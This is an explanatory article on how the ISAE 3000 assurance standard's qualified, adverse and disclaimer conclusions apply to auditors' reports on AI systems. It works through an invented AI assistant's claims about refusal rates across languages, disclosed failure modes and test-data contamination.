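# Qualified, adverse and disclaimer conclusions in assurance reports on AI systems

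## What an assurance report on an AI system concludes

An assurance report is a signed document in which an independent auditor states whether another party's claim is accurate. The best-known similar document is the audit report on a company's yearly accounts. Auditors also write assurance reports on sustainability figures, compliance with a law and the controls that protect customers' data, and since 2025 the large accounting firms have offered them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For an AI system, the claim comes from the company that developed it or a company that deploys it. If the auditor gets the necessary evidence and finds nothing significantly wrong, the conclusion is clean, or "unmodified". Otherwise the auditor has to modify it by qualifying it, giving an adverse conclusion or disclaiming a conclusion.

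The main rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for reports on anything other than historical financial information. A national edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), includes amendments up to 2022. The standard is not specific to any subject, and its examples are matters such as a hospital's emergency department, so applying it to AI takes some interpretation.

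An invented example will help. A developer sells an AI assistant and publishes a statement with three claims:

- (a) the assistant refuses at least 98% of prohibited requests in each of 12 languages;
- (b) the developer has disclosed all known serious failure modes, meaning repeatable ways in which the assistant goes badly wrong;
- (c) the developer's test questions were not in the training data.

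Claim (c) is included because a model can do well on questions that were in its training data and badly on new ones. The developer hires an auditor to report on the statement. Business customers and a regulator will read the auditor's report.

### The parties, the system and the statement

Every engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, is responsible for what is being examined. The auditor, whom the standard calls the "practitioner", gathers evidence and signs the report. The intended users, in the example the customers and the regulator, make decisions based on the statement. The developer may be one of the users but not the only one. If nobody else will use the report, the developer and the auditor can still agree to follow the standard's principles, but the auditor must restrict the report to the developer's use.

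The developer often fills two further roles, measuring the system against the benchmarks and commissioning the auditor. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, points out that in AI work the roles do not always fall to a single organisation. Suppose a bank offers the assistant to its customers, an outside laboratory runs the refusal tests and a regulator orders the report. The auditor then needs evidence from three organisations, and the bank may have no right to see the developer's training data.

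ISAE 3000 distinguishes the AI system (the "underlying subject matter") from the developer's statement about it (the "subject matter information"). In the usual kind of engagement, the auditor concludes on the statement. If the developer had claimed a refusal rate of only 60%, and the tests had supported that claim, the auditor could have given a clean conclusion even though the assistant would have been much worse. A clean conclusion also doesn't apply to subjects the statement doesn't cover, such as whether the assistant gives sound medical advice. There is some protection against a developer who picks only the flattering subjects. Before accepting a job that covers part of a larger whole, the auditor may need to consider whether that part will meet the users' needs, and whether the company is leaving out more significant areas with poorer results.

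### Criteria

Words like "refuses", "known" and "serious" mean little until they are defined in the criteria, the benchmarks against which the developer measures the system and the auditor judges the statement. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's users must have access to them. Criteria are reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Two suitable sets of criteria can still give different answers. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

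For the invented statement, the criteria might look like this.

| Claim | What the criteria fix | A possible misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Refusals | A set of 1,000 prohibited requests in each language. A reply is a refusal only if it contains no usable part of what the user asked for. | In one language the assistant refused 961 requests. The developer had counted replies that open with an apology and then comply. |
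| (b) Failure modes | "Known" covers anything in the incident log, internal test reports or user complaints at the statement's date. "Serious" means the top two grades of a published severity scale. | The incident log contains a top-grade failure that is missing from the published list. |
| (c) Test questions | A question was in the training data if the data contain it word for word, in close paraphrase or in translation. | Several hundred of the questions appear on a web page in the training data. |

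The auditor can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process and serves the users' needs. Few criteria for AI meet either condition. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, quotes the institute's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, as saying that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. The recent standard ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to auditing a company's AI management system against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* adds that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover assurance of individual AI systems and has not yet been aligned with ISAE 3000.

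The developer and auditor will therefore often work from criteria that the developer wrote or adapted. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware, who calls the preliminary talks about risks and criteria "scope negotiation". Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY says in the same article that an AI that books holidays and one that helps with heart surgery call for very different tolerances. Tailoring the criteria is reasonable, but it also lets the developer make a claim easy to meet. For example, a 98% refusal rate would mean little if an apology followed by full instructions counted as a refusal. Under ISAE 3000, criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a statement or report that misleads its users.

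### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor provides one of two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form. That opinion is still not certain, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

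For the refusal claim, reasonable assurance might mean rerunning the 12,000 requests, regrading a large sample of the replies, and testing the controls over the developer's own grading. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the test team, compare the results with those for earlier versions, and rerun the requests in two or three languages. Even in a limited engagement, an auditor who learns of a possible material misstatement must investigate until they can determine whether there is one.

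Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance can range from just above a level that would raise users' confidence more than inconsequentially to just below reasonable assurance. Limited assurance reports on two AI assistants may therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the auditor must summarise the procedures and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The quality of the criteria and the threshold for what matters to users are the same at both levels.

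### Misstatement and materiality

A misstatement is any difference between the developer's statement and what proper measurement against the criteria would have produced. It may be deliberate or accidental, and it may be an omission. Omissions matter a great deal for AI. A published list of failure modes is misstated if the developer knew of a serious one and left it out, even if every sentence in the list is true.

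A misstatement prevents a clean conclusion only if it is material. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. The auditor considers those users as a group and assumes they know something about the subject and read with reasonable care.

With 1,000 requests per language, claim (a) requires at least 980 refusals in each. A count of 979 in one language makes the claim false, though the auditor may well judge that nobody would decide differently because of one reply. A count of 900 would matter even if the other 11 languages each stood at 99.5%, giving an average of 98.7% across all 12, because the developer said "each" and customers who serve speakers of the twelfth language will have relied on that word.

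Much of the judgement about materiality is qualitative. The standard's qualitative factors include how many people the subject affects, whether the misstatement was intentional, whether it bears on compliance with a law, and whether a result misses a stated threshold. Suppose the assistant fails on 15 requests in one language. Claim (a) is true whether those replies are crude jokes or working instructions for a nerve agent. But in the second case the developer has probably found a serious failure mode. If it is missing from the list, that single omission makes claim (b) false, and it would be hard to call the omission immaterial at any percentage.

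Small errors can also combine. Thirty leaked test questions out of 12,000 is only 0.25%. But if all 30 are in a language in which the assistant refused 985 requests, and it refused those 30 only because they were in its training data, the valid count is 955, well below the threshold. The auditor therefore lists every uncorrected misstatement that is not clearly trivial and judges them both individually and together.

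### The clean report

ISAE 3000 prescribes no fixed layout, only a minimum list of contents. If all three claims held up, the developer in the example could expect a report like this one, which is invented and shortened:

> *Independent assurance report to the board of the developer*
>
> We have carried out a reasonable assurance engagement on the developer's statement of 2 November 2026 about its assistant. The statement, with claims (a) to (c), accompanies this report. The criteria are in its annex.
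>
> The test results describe one version of the assistant on the dates of testing. Later changes to the assistant, or new ways of wording a prohibited request, may produce different results.
>
> The developer is responsible for the assistant, for measuring it against the criteria and for the statement. We are responsible for an independent conclusion on the statement. We performed our work in accordance with ISAE 3000 (Revised). Our firm applies the international quality control standard, and we have complied with the independence and other ethical requirements of the international code for accountants.
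>
> We ran the 12,000 test requests again and regraded a sample of the replies. We compared the published failure modes with the incident log, internal test reports and user complaints, and interviewed the staff who keep those records. We searched the training data for the test questions. The developer has confirmed in writing that it gave us all the relevant information of which it is aware.
>
> In our opinion, the developer's statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated.
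>
> *Signature, date and place*

At the limited level, the last sentence would change to something like "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is not, in all material respects, fairly stated." The double negative is deliberate, because the auditor reports finding no material problem in a limited search and does not affirm that the statement is fairly stated.

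The auditor could also give a separate conclusion on each claim, and the level of assurance can differ between them. It would be natural to give reasonable assurance on the refusal rates and limited assurance on the failure modes, because counting refusals is easier than establishing that a company has disclosed every failure mode it knows about.

### Who offers such reports, and what else goes by the name of an audit

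The big accounting firms now sell this service. PwC UK (2025) launched formal independent assurance under standards such as the IAASB's, separate from its advisory work testing and validating AI tools. In the United States, PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes a service under the standards of the American accountants' institute (AICPA) that covers the governance, oversight and operation of AI systems. KPMG followed in September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*), and Deloitte (2026) expanded a mixture of advisory and assurance services in August. PwC UK's assurance covers "relevant AI controls", meaning a company's procedures for managing its AI. A report on controls is quite different from a conclusion about a system's behaviour, such as that an assistant refuses 98% of prohibited requests. Neither PwC UK nor Deloitte disclosed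 in its announcement how many such reports it had signed.

These firms are part of a larger and looser market. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance in Britain. Relatively few were independent third parties, the quality of what the companies sold was unclear, and providers named lack of access to information about AI systems as a barrier. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts in the field and found it fragmented and largely ad hoc. They reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, so an accounting firm paid by the developer would be a second party. ISAE 3000 allows the client to pay and relies instead on the profession's independence rules.

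Much of what people call an AI audit contains no formal conclusion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that the term covers work ranging from journalists probing a system from outside to a company testing its own system before release. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, but the explicit minimum is an analysis of disparate impact, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. An employer can publish those ratios without anyone giving an opinion on them. Lam and colleagues propose a stricter "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks the evidence against public criteria and publishes a formal opinion. The IAASB similarly distinguishes assurance from consulting and from agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks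 and reports the findings without concluding on them.

A document called an assurance report does not necessarily meet the requirements of ISAE 3000. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a report template, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, which provides for an "opinion" on whether the process behind a system complies with responsible AI standards and best practices. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would first have to name those standards, because best practice in general is too vague to serve as a criterion.

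The loose use of "auditor" now has practical consequences. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The term "external auditor" would cover a firm that signs a conclusion under ISAE 3000, but in ordinary usage it would also cover a consultant who hands over a private list of recommendations.

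## How the standard decides which conclusion to give

An auditor who cannot give a clean conclusion has three others to choose from. The choice depends on whether the auditor has found that the developer's statement is wrong or lacks the evidence to rule that out, and on whether the effect, or possible effect, is pervasive. Roughly, an effect is pervasive when it reaches so much of the statement, or a part so central to it, that users could not rely on the rest.

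| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| Evidence is missing and the statement may be wrong | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

This table comes from financial auditing, where International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised) governs modified opinions on company accounts. *Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the edition from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, contains almost the same table. ISAE 3000 explains the same scheme only in prose, across several paragraphs of its original text, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). The 2022 update from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants keeps the same rules, but many of the A-numbered explanatory paragraphs are one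 number higher.

### From the evidence to the conclusion

Under paragraph 64, the auditor must first judge whether they have enough evidence and whether it is good enough, and try to get more if necessary. They must consider evidence against the developer's statement as well as evidence for it. Suppose the developer's test log supports a refusal rate of 98% in Portuguese, but a university's test of the same assistant puts it at 90%. The auditor cannot ignore the university's result just because it was not part of the plan.

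Under paragraph 65, the auditor then decides whether the uncorrected misstatements are material. The developer can therefore keep a misstatement out of this decision by correcting it before the auditor signs. If the lowest count in any language is 961 refusals out of 1,000, for example, the developer can change its claim from "at least 98%" to "at least 96%". Customers then get a weaker claim, and the auditor has no reason to modify the conclusion over that misstatement.

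If the auditor cannot get enough good evidence, there is a scope limitation, and paragraph 66 requires a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or, where the law allows, withdrawal from the engagement. The auditor need not suspect that anything is wrong. A developer with honest staff and an excellent record can still receive a modified conclusion if the auditor cannot check its claims.

The auditor considers materiality before the two questions in the table. Under paragraphs 72 and 74, the auditor gives an unmodified conclusion if the misstatements are not material and the missing evidence could not have a material effect. Otherwise the auditor must modify the conclusion. Paragraph 74 allows a qualified or adverse conclusion for a misstatement, and a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer for missing evidence. Under paragraph 75, the auditor qualifies the conclusion when the effects are "not so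 material and pervasive as to require" the more severe option.

ISAE 3000 does not explicitly state when an adverse conclusion is due, so the auditor works it out by elimination. By contrast, ISA 705 directly requires an auditor of accounts to give an adverse opinion when misstatements are both material and pervasive, and to disclaim an opinion when undetected misstatements could be both.

The three modified conclusions also differ in how much users can learn from them. After a qualified conclusion, users can still rely on the statement apart from the exception. After an adverse conclusion, they know that the statement is wrong, because the auditor had enough evidence to establish this. A disclaimer leaves them with no view from the auditor on whether the statement as a whole is true.

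### What "pervasive" means

Explanatory paragraph A188 defines pervasive effects. In the auditor's professional judgement, they are effects that:

- (a) are not confined to specific aspects of the statement;
- (b) are confined in that way, but represent or could represent a substantial proportion of the statement; or
- (c) in relation to disclosures, are fundamental to users' understanding of the statement.

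Any one of these is enough to make an effect pervasive. If the developer tested an older version of the assistant than the one it sells, all 12 refusal rates describe the wrong product, and the list of failure modes may too. That effect is pervasive under (a). In one of ISA 705's sample reports, a company has left a newly acquired subsidiary out of its group accounts. Including the subsidiary would have materially changed many of the figures, so the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

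Two other sample reports in ISA 705 illustrate (b). In both, the auditor cannot see the financial information of a company in which the client has invested. In the first, the investment is one foreign associate among the group's assets, and the auditor gives a qualified opinion. In the second, it is a joint venture that makes up over 90% of the group's net assets, and the auditor disclaims an opinion. The opinions differ because much more of the accounts depends on the investment in the second case.

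The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), staff guidance on a separate standard for sustainability reports, gives newer examples from outside accounting. In one, a company cannot support its figures on deforestation-free products at a location that brings in 80% of its revenue, which may lead to a disclaimer. In another, a company omits legally required disclosures on a matter of particular interest to its users. The staff treat those disclosures as fundamental to users' understanding, and so treat their omission as possible grounds for an adverse conclusion.

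That last example is similar to an AI developer's list of failure modes. Suppose the list has 40 entries but omits a forty-first, that the assistant can reveal one customer's documents to another. The omission is about 2% of a complete list, so it would not be pervasive under (b). But a business customer might consider this flaw the most important fact about the product, so the auditor could call the omission pervasive under (c).

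Pervasiveness is defined by effects on the developer's statement, so harm to people matters only indirectly. A failure that might help somebody make a weapon could still affect only one line of the statement. Its seriousness would certainly count towards materiality, but would count towards pervasiveness only if users needed to know about the failure to understand the statement as a whole.

### "Substantial proportion" when there is no total

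The main difficulty in applying this scheme to AI is (b), because a model's behaviour has no total comparable to those in company accounts. Amounts in accounts are in one currency and add up to totals, so auditors can agree that an amount is 30% of net assets, even though they may disagree about whether that is substantial.

In the earlier example of the shortfall in Portuguese, the assistant refused 961 requests. The developer reported 985 because it also counted 24 replies that open with an apology and then comply. How much of the refusal claim is wrong?

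| What the auditor counts | Affected share |
|---|---|
| Replies wrongly counted as refusals | 24 of 12,000, or 0.2% |
| Languages that miss the 98% threshold | 1 of 12, or 8.3% |
| Customers' conversations, if 60% of them are in Portuguese | 60% |
| Expected harm from failures to refuse | Unknown |

Each of these is a reasonable way to describe the same error, and ISAE 3000 has no rule for choosing among them. The developer also has some control over the result. If it adds 12 languages in which the assistant does well, the share of failing languages falls from 8.3% to 4.2%, although nothing has improved for Portuguese speakers. The share of replies can be just as arbitrary, because somebody picked the thousand requests in the test set from the practically unlimited number that people might type.

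It is also unclear whether a failure in Portuguese is confined to Portuguese, because a user of any of the 12 languages can translate a prohibited request into Portuguese first. Based on the text of A188, a qualified conclusion still seems better in the ordinary case, because the other 11 published rates are correct. The argument for an adverse conclusion is much stronger if most of the customers' conversations are in Portuguese.

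Explanatory paragraph A100 offers some help, although it is about materiality. In its example, a company has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken a tenth. The auditor may consider how significant the tenth provision is and how it relates to the other nine, which is more sensible than scoring the company at 90%. For the AI assistant, this would mean asking whether one claim supports another. Claim (c) is only one of three, but if test questions did leak into the training data, the refusal rates in claim (a) may be too high.

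The developer and the auditor could reduce the problem by agreeing before the tests which proportion will count. For example, they might weight each language by its share of customers' conversations and treat anything above a quarter as substantial. The auditor could then publish this threshold for pervasiveness next to the materiality levels that a longer report may already disclose under explanatory paragraph A160. ISAE 3000 does not require any of this, and a developer would prefer a measure that made its likely failures look small. Agreeing on the measure in advance would still be better than choosing it after the results are in.

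### The wording of a modified report

Under paragraph 69, a report with a modified conclusion must have a section that describes the problem and a section that contains the conclusion. Explanatory paragraph A182 suggests headings such as "Basis for Qualified Conclusion" and "Qualified Conclusion". For the shortfall in Portuguese, the two sections might look like this invented example, which adapts the standard's sample wording to a reasonable assurance engagement:

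> *Basis for qualified conclusion*
>
> The developer states that the assistant refuses at least 98% of prohibited requests in each of 12 languages. In Portuguese it refused 961 of 1,000 requests, or 96.1%. The developer's count of 985 includes 24 replies that open with an apology and then give the user what they asked for.
>
> *Qualified conclusion*
>
> In our opinion, except for the effect of the matter described under "Basis for qualified conclusion", the developer's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects.

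When the problem is missing evidence, the auditor writes "possible effect" instead of "effect". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor keeps the "except for" clause and writes the rest of the sentence in the usual negative form.

An adverse conclusion would be blunter:

> Because of the significance of the matter described under "Basis for adverse conclusion", the developer's statement is not fairly stated.

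And a disclaimer:

> Because of the significance of the matter described under "Basis for disclaimer of conclusion", we could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to form a conclusion on the developer's statement. We therefore express no conclusion on it.

The standard's samples for these last two are the same for both levels of assurance.

A qualified conclusion must use the words "except for". ISA 705 rules out "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough, and the same objection applies to AI reports. If an auditor wrote that a claim about a model's refusals was fairly stated "subject to the limitations of testing", customers could not tell whether the auditor was qualifying the conclusion or just describing how tests work.

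Paragraph 68 also requires the auditor to keep the conclusion separate from findings and recommendations that are not meant to affect it. The auditor therefore cannot give a clean conclusion and report a material failure only in a list of suggested improvements. An Emphasis of Matter paragraph would not be enough either. It points users to something already in the statement, and the IAASB's staff note that it is no substitute for a modified conclusion.

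ISAE 3000 requires only "a description" of the problem. ISA 705, which applies to audits of financial statements, is stricter. It requires the auditor to quantify a misstated amount where practicable, explain how a narrative passage is wrong, and describe the nature of anything the company left out. An auditor of an AI system should ideally do the same. "We identified exceptions in multilingual testing" is a description, but a customer in Lisbon needs to know which languages had exceptions and how many there were.

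A long account of the auditor's work can make a report with a disclaimer look more reassuring than it is. The IAASB's staff advise auditors of sustainability reports to write that they "were engaged to conduct" the work, and to leave out the usual summary of procedures when they disclaim a limited assurance conclusion. ISAE 3000 also requires this summary and has no express exception for disclaimers. An auditor who lists 12,000 test requests in a report that reaches no conclusion should at least explain what evidence was still missing.

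### A known error alongside missing evidence

Suppose the developer will not let the auditor search its training data. Leaked test questions could have raised all 12 refusal rates, so the auditor decides to disclaim a conclusion. But the auditor has already found the shortfall in Portuguese while regrading the replies. Under paragraph 76, the report must clearly describe both the missing evidence and the misstatement.

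Without this rule, a developer that expected bad results would have a reason to withhold evidence. Many readers would probably find "we express no conclusion" less damaging than "not fairly stated", and the known failure would stay out of the report. Paragraph 76 weakens that incentive but does not remove it. It covers only misstatements the auditor knows about, so a developer that blocks access on the first day may leave the auditor with no misstatements to describe.

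ISAE 3000 does not specify which conclusion takes priority when a known misstatement is pervasive and other evidence is missing. An adverse conclusion seems right. If seven of the 12 refusal rates are wrong, nothing in the training data could make them correct, and a disclaimer would suggest more doubt than the auditor has.

The corresponding rule in ISA 705 is broader. Even after giving an adverse opinion, a financial statement auditor must describe every other matter they know of that would have required a modification. An auditor who applied this rule to an AI system would have to report every material failure they knew of, even if the worst one alone justified an adverse conclusion.

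### When a limited engagement raises a suspicion

In a limited assurance engagement, an auditor who notices a sign of a possible material misstatement must investigate it before modifying the conclusion (paragraph 49L).

A result within the permitted range can still trigger further procedures if it is close to the limit. In an example from the standard, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, the criteria allow an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%, so further procedures may be necessary. By contrast, a possible error of 100 units would not usually require further procedures when the threshold for materiality is 10,000 units.

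For the AI assistant, claim (a) allows 20 failures per 1,000 requests in each language. Suppose the auditor regrades 200 of the Portuguese replies and finds three that are not refusals. At the same rate there would be 15 failures in the full thousand, which is within the limit but not comfortably. The auditor might regrade the other 800 replies. There are then three possible outcomes:

- The full count is 15 or so, and this matter gives the auditor no reason to modify the conclusion.
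- The full count is well above 20, and the auditor qualifies the conclusion or makes it adverse.
- The developer has deleted the other 800 replies and no longer runs that version of the assistant. If no other evidence settles the matter, it becomes a scope limitation, and the auditor qualifies or disclaims the conclusion if the possible effect is material.

An auditor therefore cannot give a clean limited conclusion while a suspicion of a material misstatement is unresolved, or an adverse one on suspicion alone. So an adverse conclusion should be about as well founded in a limited engagement as in a reasonable one. The weakness of limited assurance is in its clean conclusions, because an auditor who reran the requests in three languages may never have suspected a failure in a fourth.

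The equivalent rule for a reasonable assurance engagement is paragraph 49R. An auditor who finds evidence that conflicts with their original risk assessment must revise the assessment and change the planned procedures.

### Whether separate conclusions can shrink a problem

Explanatory paragraph A2 allows separate conclusions, so a developer could ask the auditor to divide the statement into parts to make a pervasive problem a confined one. The table compares the two forms of report, with separate conclusions on each language and on claims (b) and (c).

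| What the auditor finds | One conclusion on the whole statement | Separate conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| One language misses the threshold | Probably qualified | Adverse for that language, clean for the other 11 |
| Seven languages miss the threshold | Probably adverse | Adverse for seven languages, clean for five |
| The auditor cannot search the training data | Qualified or disclaimed, depending on how far leaked questions could have raised the refusal rates | Disclaimed for claim (c). Clean for a language only if other evidence shows that leaks did not affect its result |

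In the first row, dividing the statement makes the conclusion on Portuguese more severe, because the error now affects everything the conclusion covers. The IAASB's staff give a similar example of a report that covers only a company's water usage. Several uncorrected material misstatements may lead to an adverse conclusion on that report, and a failure of the company's systems may lead to a disclaimer. In a broad sustainability report, the same problems might have affected only one of many chapters.

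A developer can make a problem look smaller more easily by combining claims than by separating them. It could put one doubtful claim about serious failure modes into a statement with 20 claims that are easy to support, about documentation and staff training. If the doubtful claim proved false, the developer could argue that the problem affected only one claim in 21 and hope for a qualified conclusion. The auditor could still treat the problem as fundamental to users' understanding, but that would be a judgement the developer could dispute.

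A drawback of separate conclusions is that the developer in the second row of the table could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had given it clean conclusions on five languages. Under ISA 705, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole, or disclaims an opinion on them, cannot include a clean opinion on part of them in the same report under the same accounting framework, because the two would contradict each other. The requirements of ISAE 3000 contain no similar rule.

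Even under ISA 705, an auditor may give a clean opinion on a company's year-end financial position while disclaiming one on its results and cash flows. The two don't contradict each other because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole. By analogy, an auditor can properly give separate conclusions on an AI developer's claims without giving an overall one. Adding an overall adverse conclusion to five clean ones would be harder to defend.

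The auditor must also avoid treating connected claims as independent. In the third row, if nobody knows whether the test questions were in the training data, the auditor may not have enough evidence for the refusal rates either, even with a perfect count of the replies. A clean conclusion on claim (a) next to a disclaimer on claim (c) would make sense only if the auditor had dealt with that doubt in another way, such as by running new test questions that the developer had never seen.

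Paragraph 29 provides some protection once the terms of the engagement are agreed. The auditor must not agree to change them without reasonable justification, and must not disregard evidence obtained before a change. If the terms provide for one conclusion, a developer that asks for 14 conclusions after seeing the results will need a reason other than those results.

### Guidance from neighbouring fields

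Another rule in ISA 705 has no close equivalent in ISAE 3000. In extremely rare cases, a financial auditor must disclaim an opinion despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because the uncertainties may interact in ways that make an overall opinion impossible. The same problem could easily arise with an AI system. An auditor might have good evidence on how an assistant behaves with web access and how it behaves after a customer has retrained it, but be unable to judge how a retrained assistant behaves with web access. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor would have to argue that evidence about the combination is missing and treat the problem as a scope limitation.

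Under the second rule, an auditor of accounts who expects to modify an opinion must tell the people who oversee the company's management and give them the proposed wording. They can then dispute the facts or provide more evidence. Paragraph 78 of ISAE 3000 requires the auditor only to consider whether any matter needs communicating. Advance warning seems sensible with an AI developer, since the board may not know that its engineers have refused a request for logs.

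Neither ISA 705 nor the guidance on sustainability reports binds an auditor of an AI system. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) applies to sustainability information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. *Snapshot of ISSA 5000* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Pakistan (ICAP), confirms that ISAE 3000 remains in force for other subjects. The staff's sample reports are still helpful for AI because they apply the word "pervasive" to claims that are not measured in money.

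Auditors may have to rely on such comparisons for some time. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no project on AI assurance. In March 2026 the board added a study of assurance on other specific subjects and named only one example, the digital tagging of company reports. It has not yet decided whether a new standard will follow.

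## When the auditor finds failures the developer did not disclose

When good evidence shows a material misstatement that the developer will not correct, the auditor must give either a qualified or an adverse conclusion. The most useful guidance on which to give is the IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021), which the board wrote for reports on sustainability and similar subjects. It is not binding, and its examples cover topics like carbon emissions and hospital waiting times, but many of them carry over to AI.

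### Sampling the refusal rates

The earlier examples used a fixed set of 1,000 requests per language, so the count gave the exact result. If the criteria instead define the refusal rate over all prohibited requests of a certain kind, and the auditor writes 500 new requests in each language, each count gives only an estimate of the true rate. The table shows three possible results with their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit each count reasonably well.

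| Language | Refusals out of 500 | 95% interval | Is the true rate at least 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 355 (71%) | 67% to 75% | No |
| Korean | 485 (97%) | 95.1% to 98.2% | Unclear |
| German | 497 (99.4%) | 98.3% to 99.8% | Yes |

With 500 requests, a count of 483 or lower puts the whole interval below 98%, and a count of 497 or higher puts it above. For any count from 484 to 496, the interval includes 98% and the test is inconclusive. An assistant that truly refuses 99% of prohibited requests would land in that range about three times in four, so 500 requests is a rather small test for this claim. ISAE 3000 does not set a confidence level, so the auditor has to pick one, preferably before testing starts.

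### One language fails badly

The Vietnamese result is clearly material. The claim allows two prohibited requests in 100 to get through, and in Vietnamese about 29 do.

Before treating the problem as confined to Vietnamese, the auditor should find out why the developer's figure was wrong. The IAASB suggests considering whether the nature and cause of a misstatement point to others elsewhere. If the developer never tested Vietnamese and simply copied the English figure, it may have taken the same shortcut in other parts of the statement. Suppose, though, that the cause was a faulty grading script that the developer used only for Vietnamese, and that the other 11 languages all scored 497 or more. The report might then read:

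> *Basis for qualified conclusion*
>
> The developer states that the assistant refuses at least 98% of prohibited requests in each of 12 languages. In Vietnamese, it refused 355 of our 500 test requests, or 71% (95% confidence interval: 67% to 75%). The developer's higher figure came from a grading script that counted incomplete answers as refusals. We found no evidence that the developer used this script for the other languages. The developer has declined to correct its statement.
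>
> *Qualified conclusion*
>
> In our opinion, except for the effect of the matter described under "Basis for qualified conclusion", the developer's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects.

### Seven languages fail

If seven of the 12 languages fail, "except for" would remove more of the refusal claim than it left standing. The auditor should give an adverse conclusion:

> *Basis for adverse conclusion*
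>
> The developer states that the assistant refuses at least 98% of prohibited requests in each of 12 languages. In seven of them, it refused a much smaller share of our 500 test requests: 355 in Vietnamese (71%), 362 in Swahili (72%), 381 in Bengali (76%), 398 in Thai (80%), 420 in Turkish (84%), 441 in Polish (88%) and 452 in Indonesian (90%). The 95% confidence interval for each of these languages lies entirely below 98%. Our results for the other five languages support the claim.
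>
> *Adverse conclusion*
>
> Because of the significance of the matter described under "Basis for adverse conclusion", the developer's statement is not fairly stated.

Seven wrong rates are a substantial proportion of the statement on most ways of counting, even though the developer might object that claims (b) and (c) are still true. The statement would also lead readers to believe that the assistant's refusals work across languages, which is false. The IAASB advises auditors to consider whether the overall message of a report is misleading, not only whether each part is accurate.

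The choice would be harder if the system failed in three or four languages. The auditor would then have to consider how many customers use those languages and whether the failures have a common cause.

### One language comes close

A true rate of 98% or 96% could easily produce 485 refusals, so the Korean result neither proves nor refutes the claim. The auditor can't yet report a misstatement or give a clean conclusion on the Korean rate.

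The obvious next step is more testing. Suppose the auditor runs another 1,500 Korean requests, for a total of 2,000:

- If the assistant refuses 1,940 in total (97%), the interval is 96.2% to 97.7%, and the claim is false for Korean.
- If it refuses 1,975 in total (98.8%), the interval is 98.2% to 99.2%, and the claim holds.
- If it refuses 1,960 in total (98%), the auditor still doesn't know.

The auditor should fix the size of the second test in advance, because someone who keeps adding requests until the result looks good will eventually get one by luck. Luck can also work against the developer. If the true rate were exactly 98% in all 12 languages, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one fell clearly below 98% in a test of 500. That is another reason to retest a single narrow failure before reporting it, although luck could not explain a result like 71%.

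If the doubt remains after all reasonable testing, there is a scope limitation. If only one language is in doubt, the auditor would probably qualify the conclusion.

If the larger test confirms a rate of 97%, the auditor must decide whether the difference from the reported 98.6% is material. The IAASB gives an example in which a chief executive earns a bonus if customer satisfaction reaches 75%. The company reports 77%, but the true score is 74%. The error is likely to be material because it turns a missed target into an achieved one. If the target had been 90%, the same error might not matter, because the company would have missed it either way. By the same reasoning, a developer that reported 98.6% for Korean when the true rate was 97% has probably made a material misstatement. If it had claimed only "at least 90%", the difference would probably not matter.

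This doesn't settle every narrow failure. In an example from the standard, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a hospital's emergency department meets three criteria and narrowly fails a fourth. The standard leaves the auditor to judge whether the department still offers value for money as a whole.

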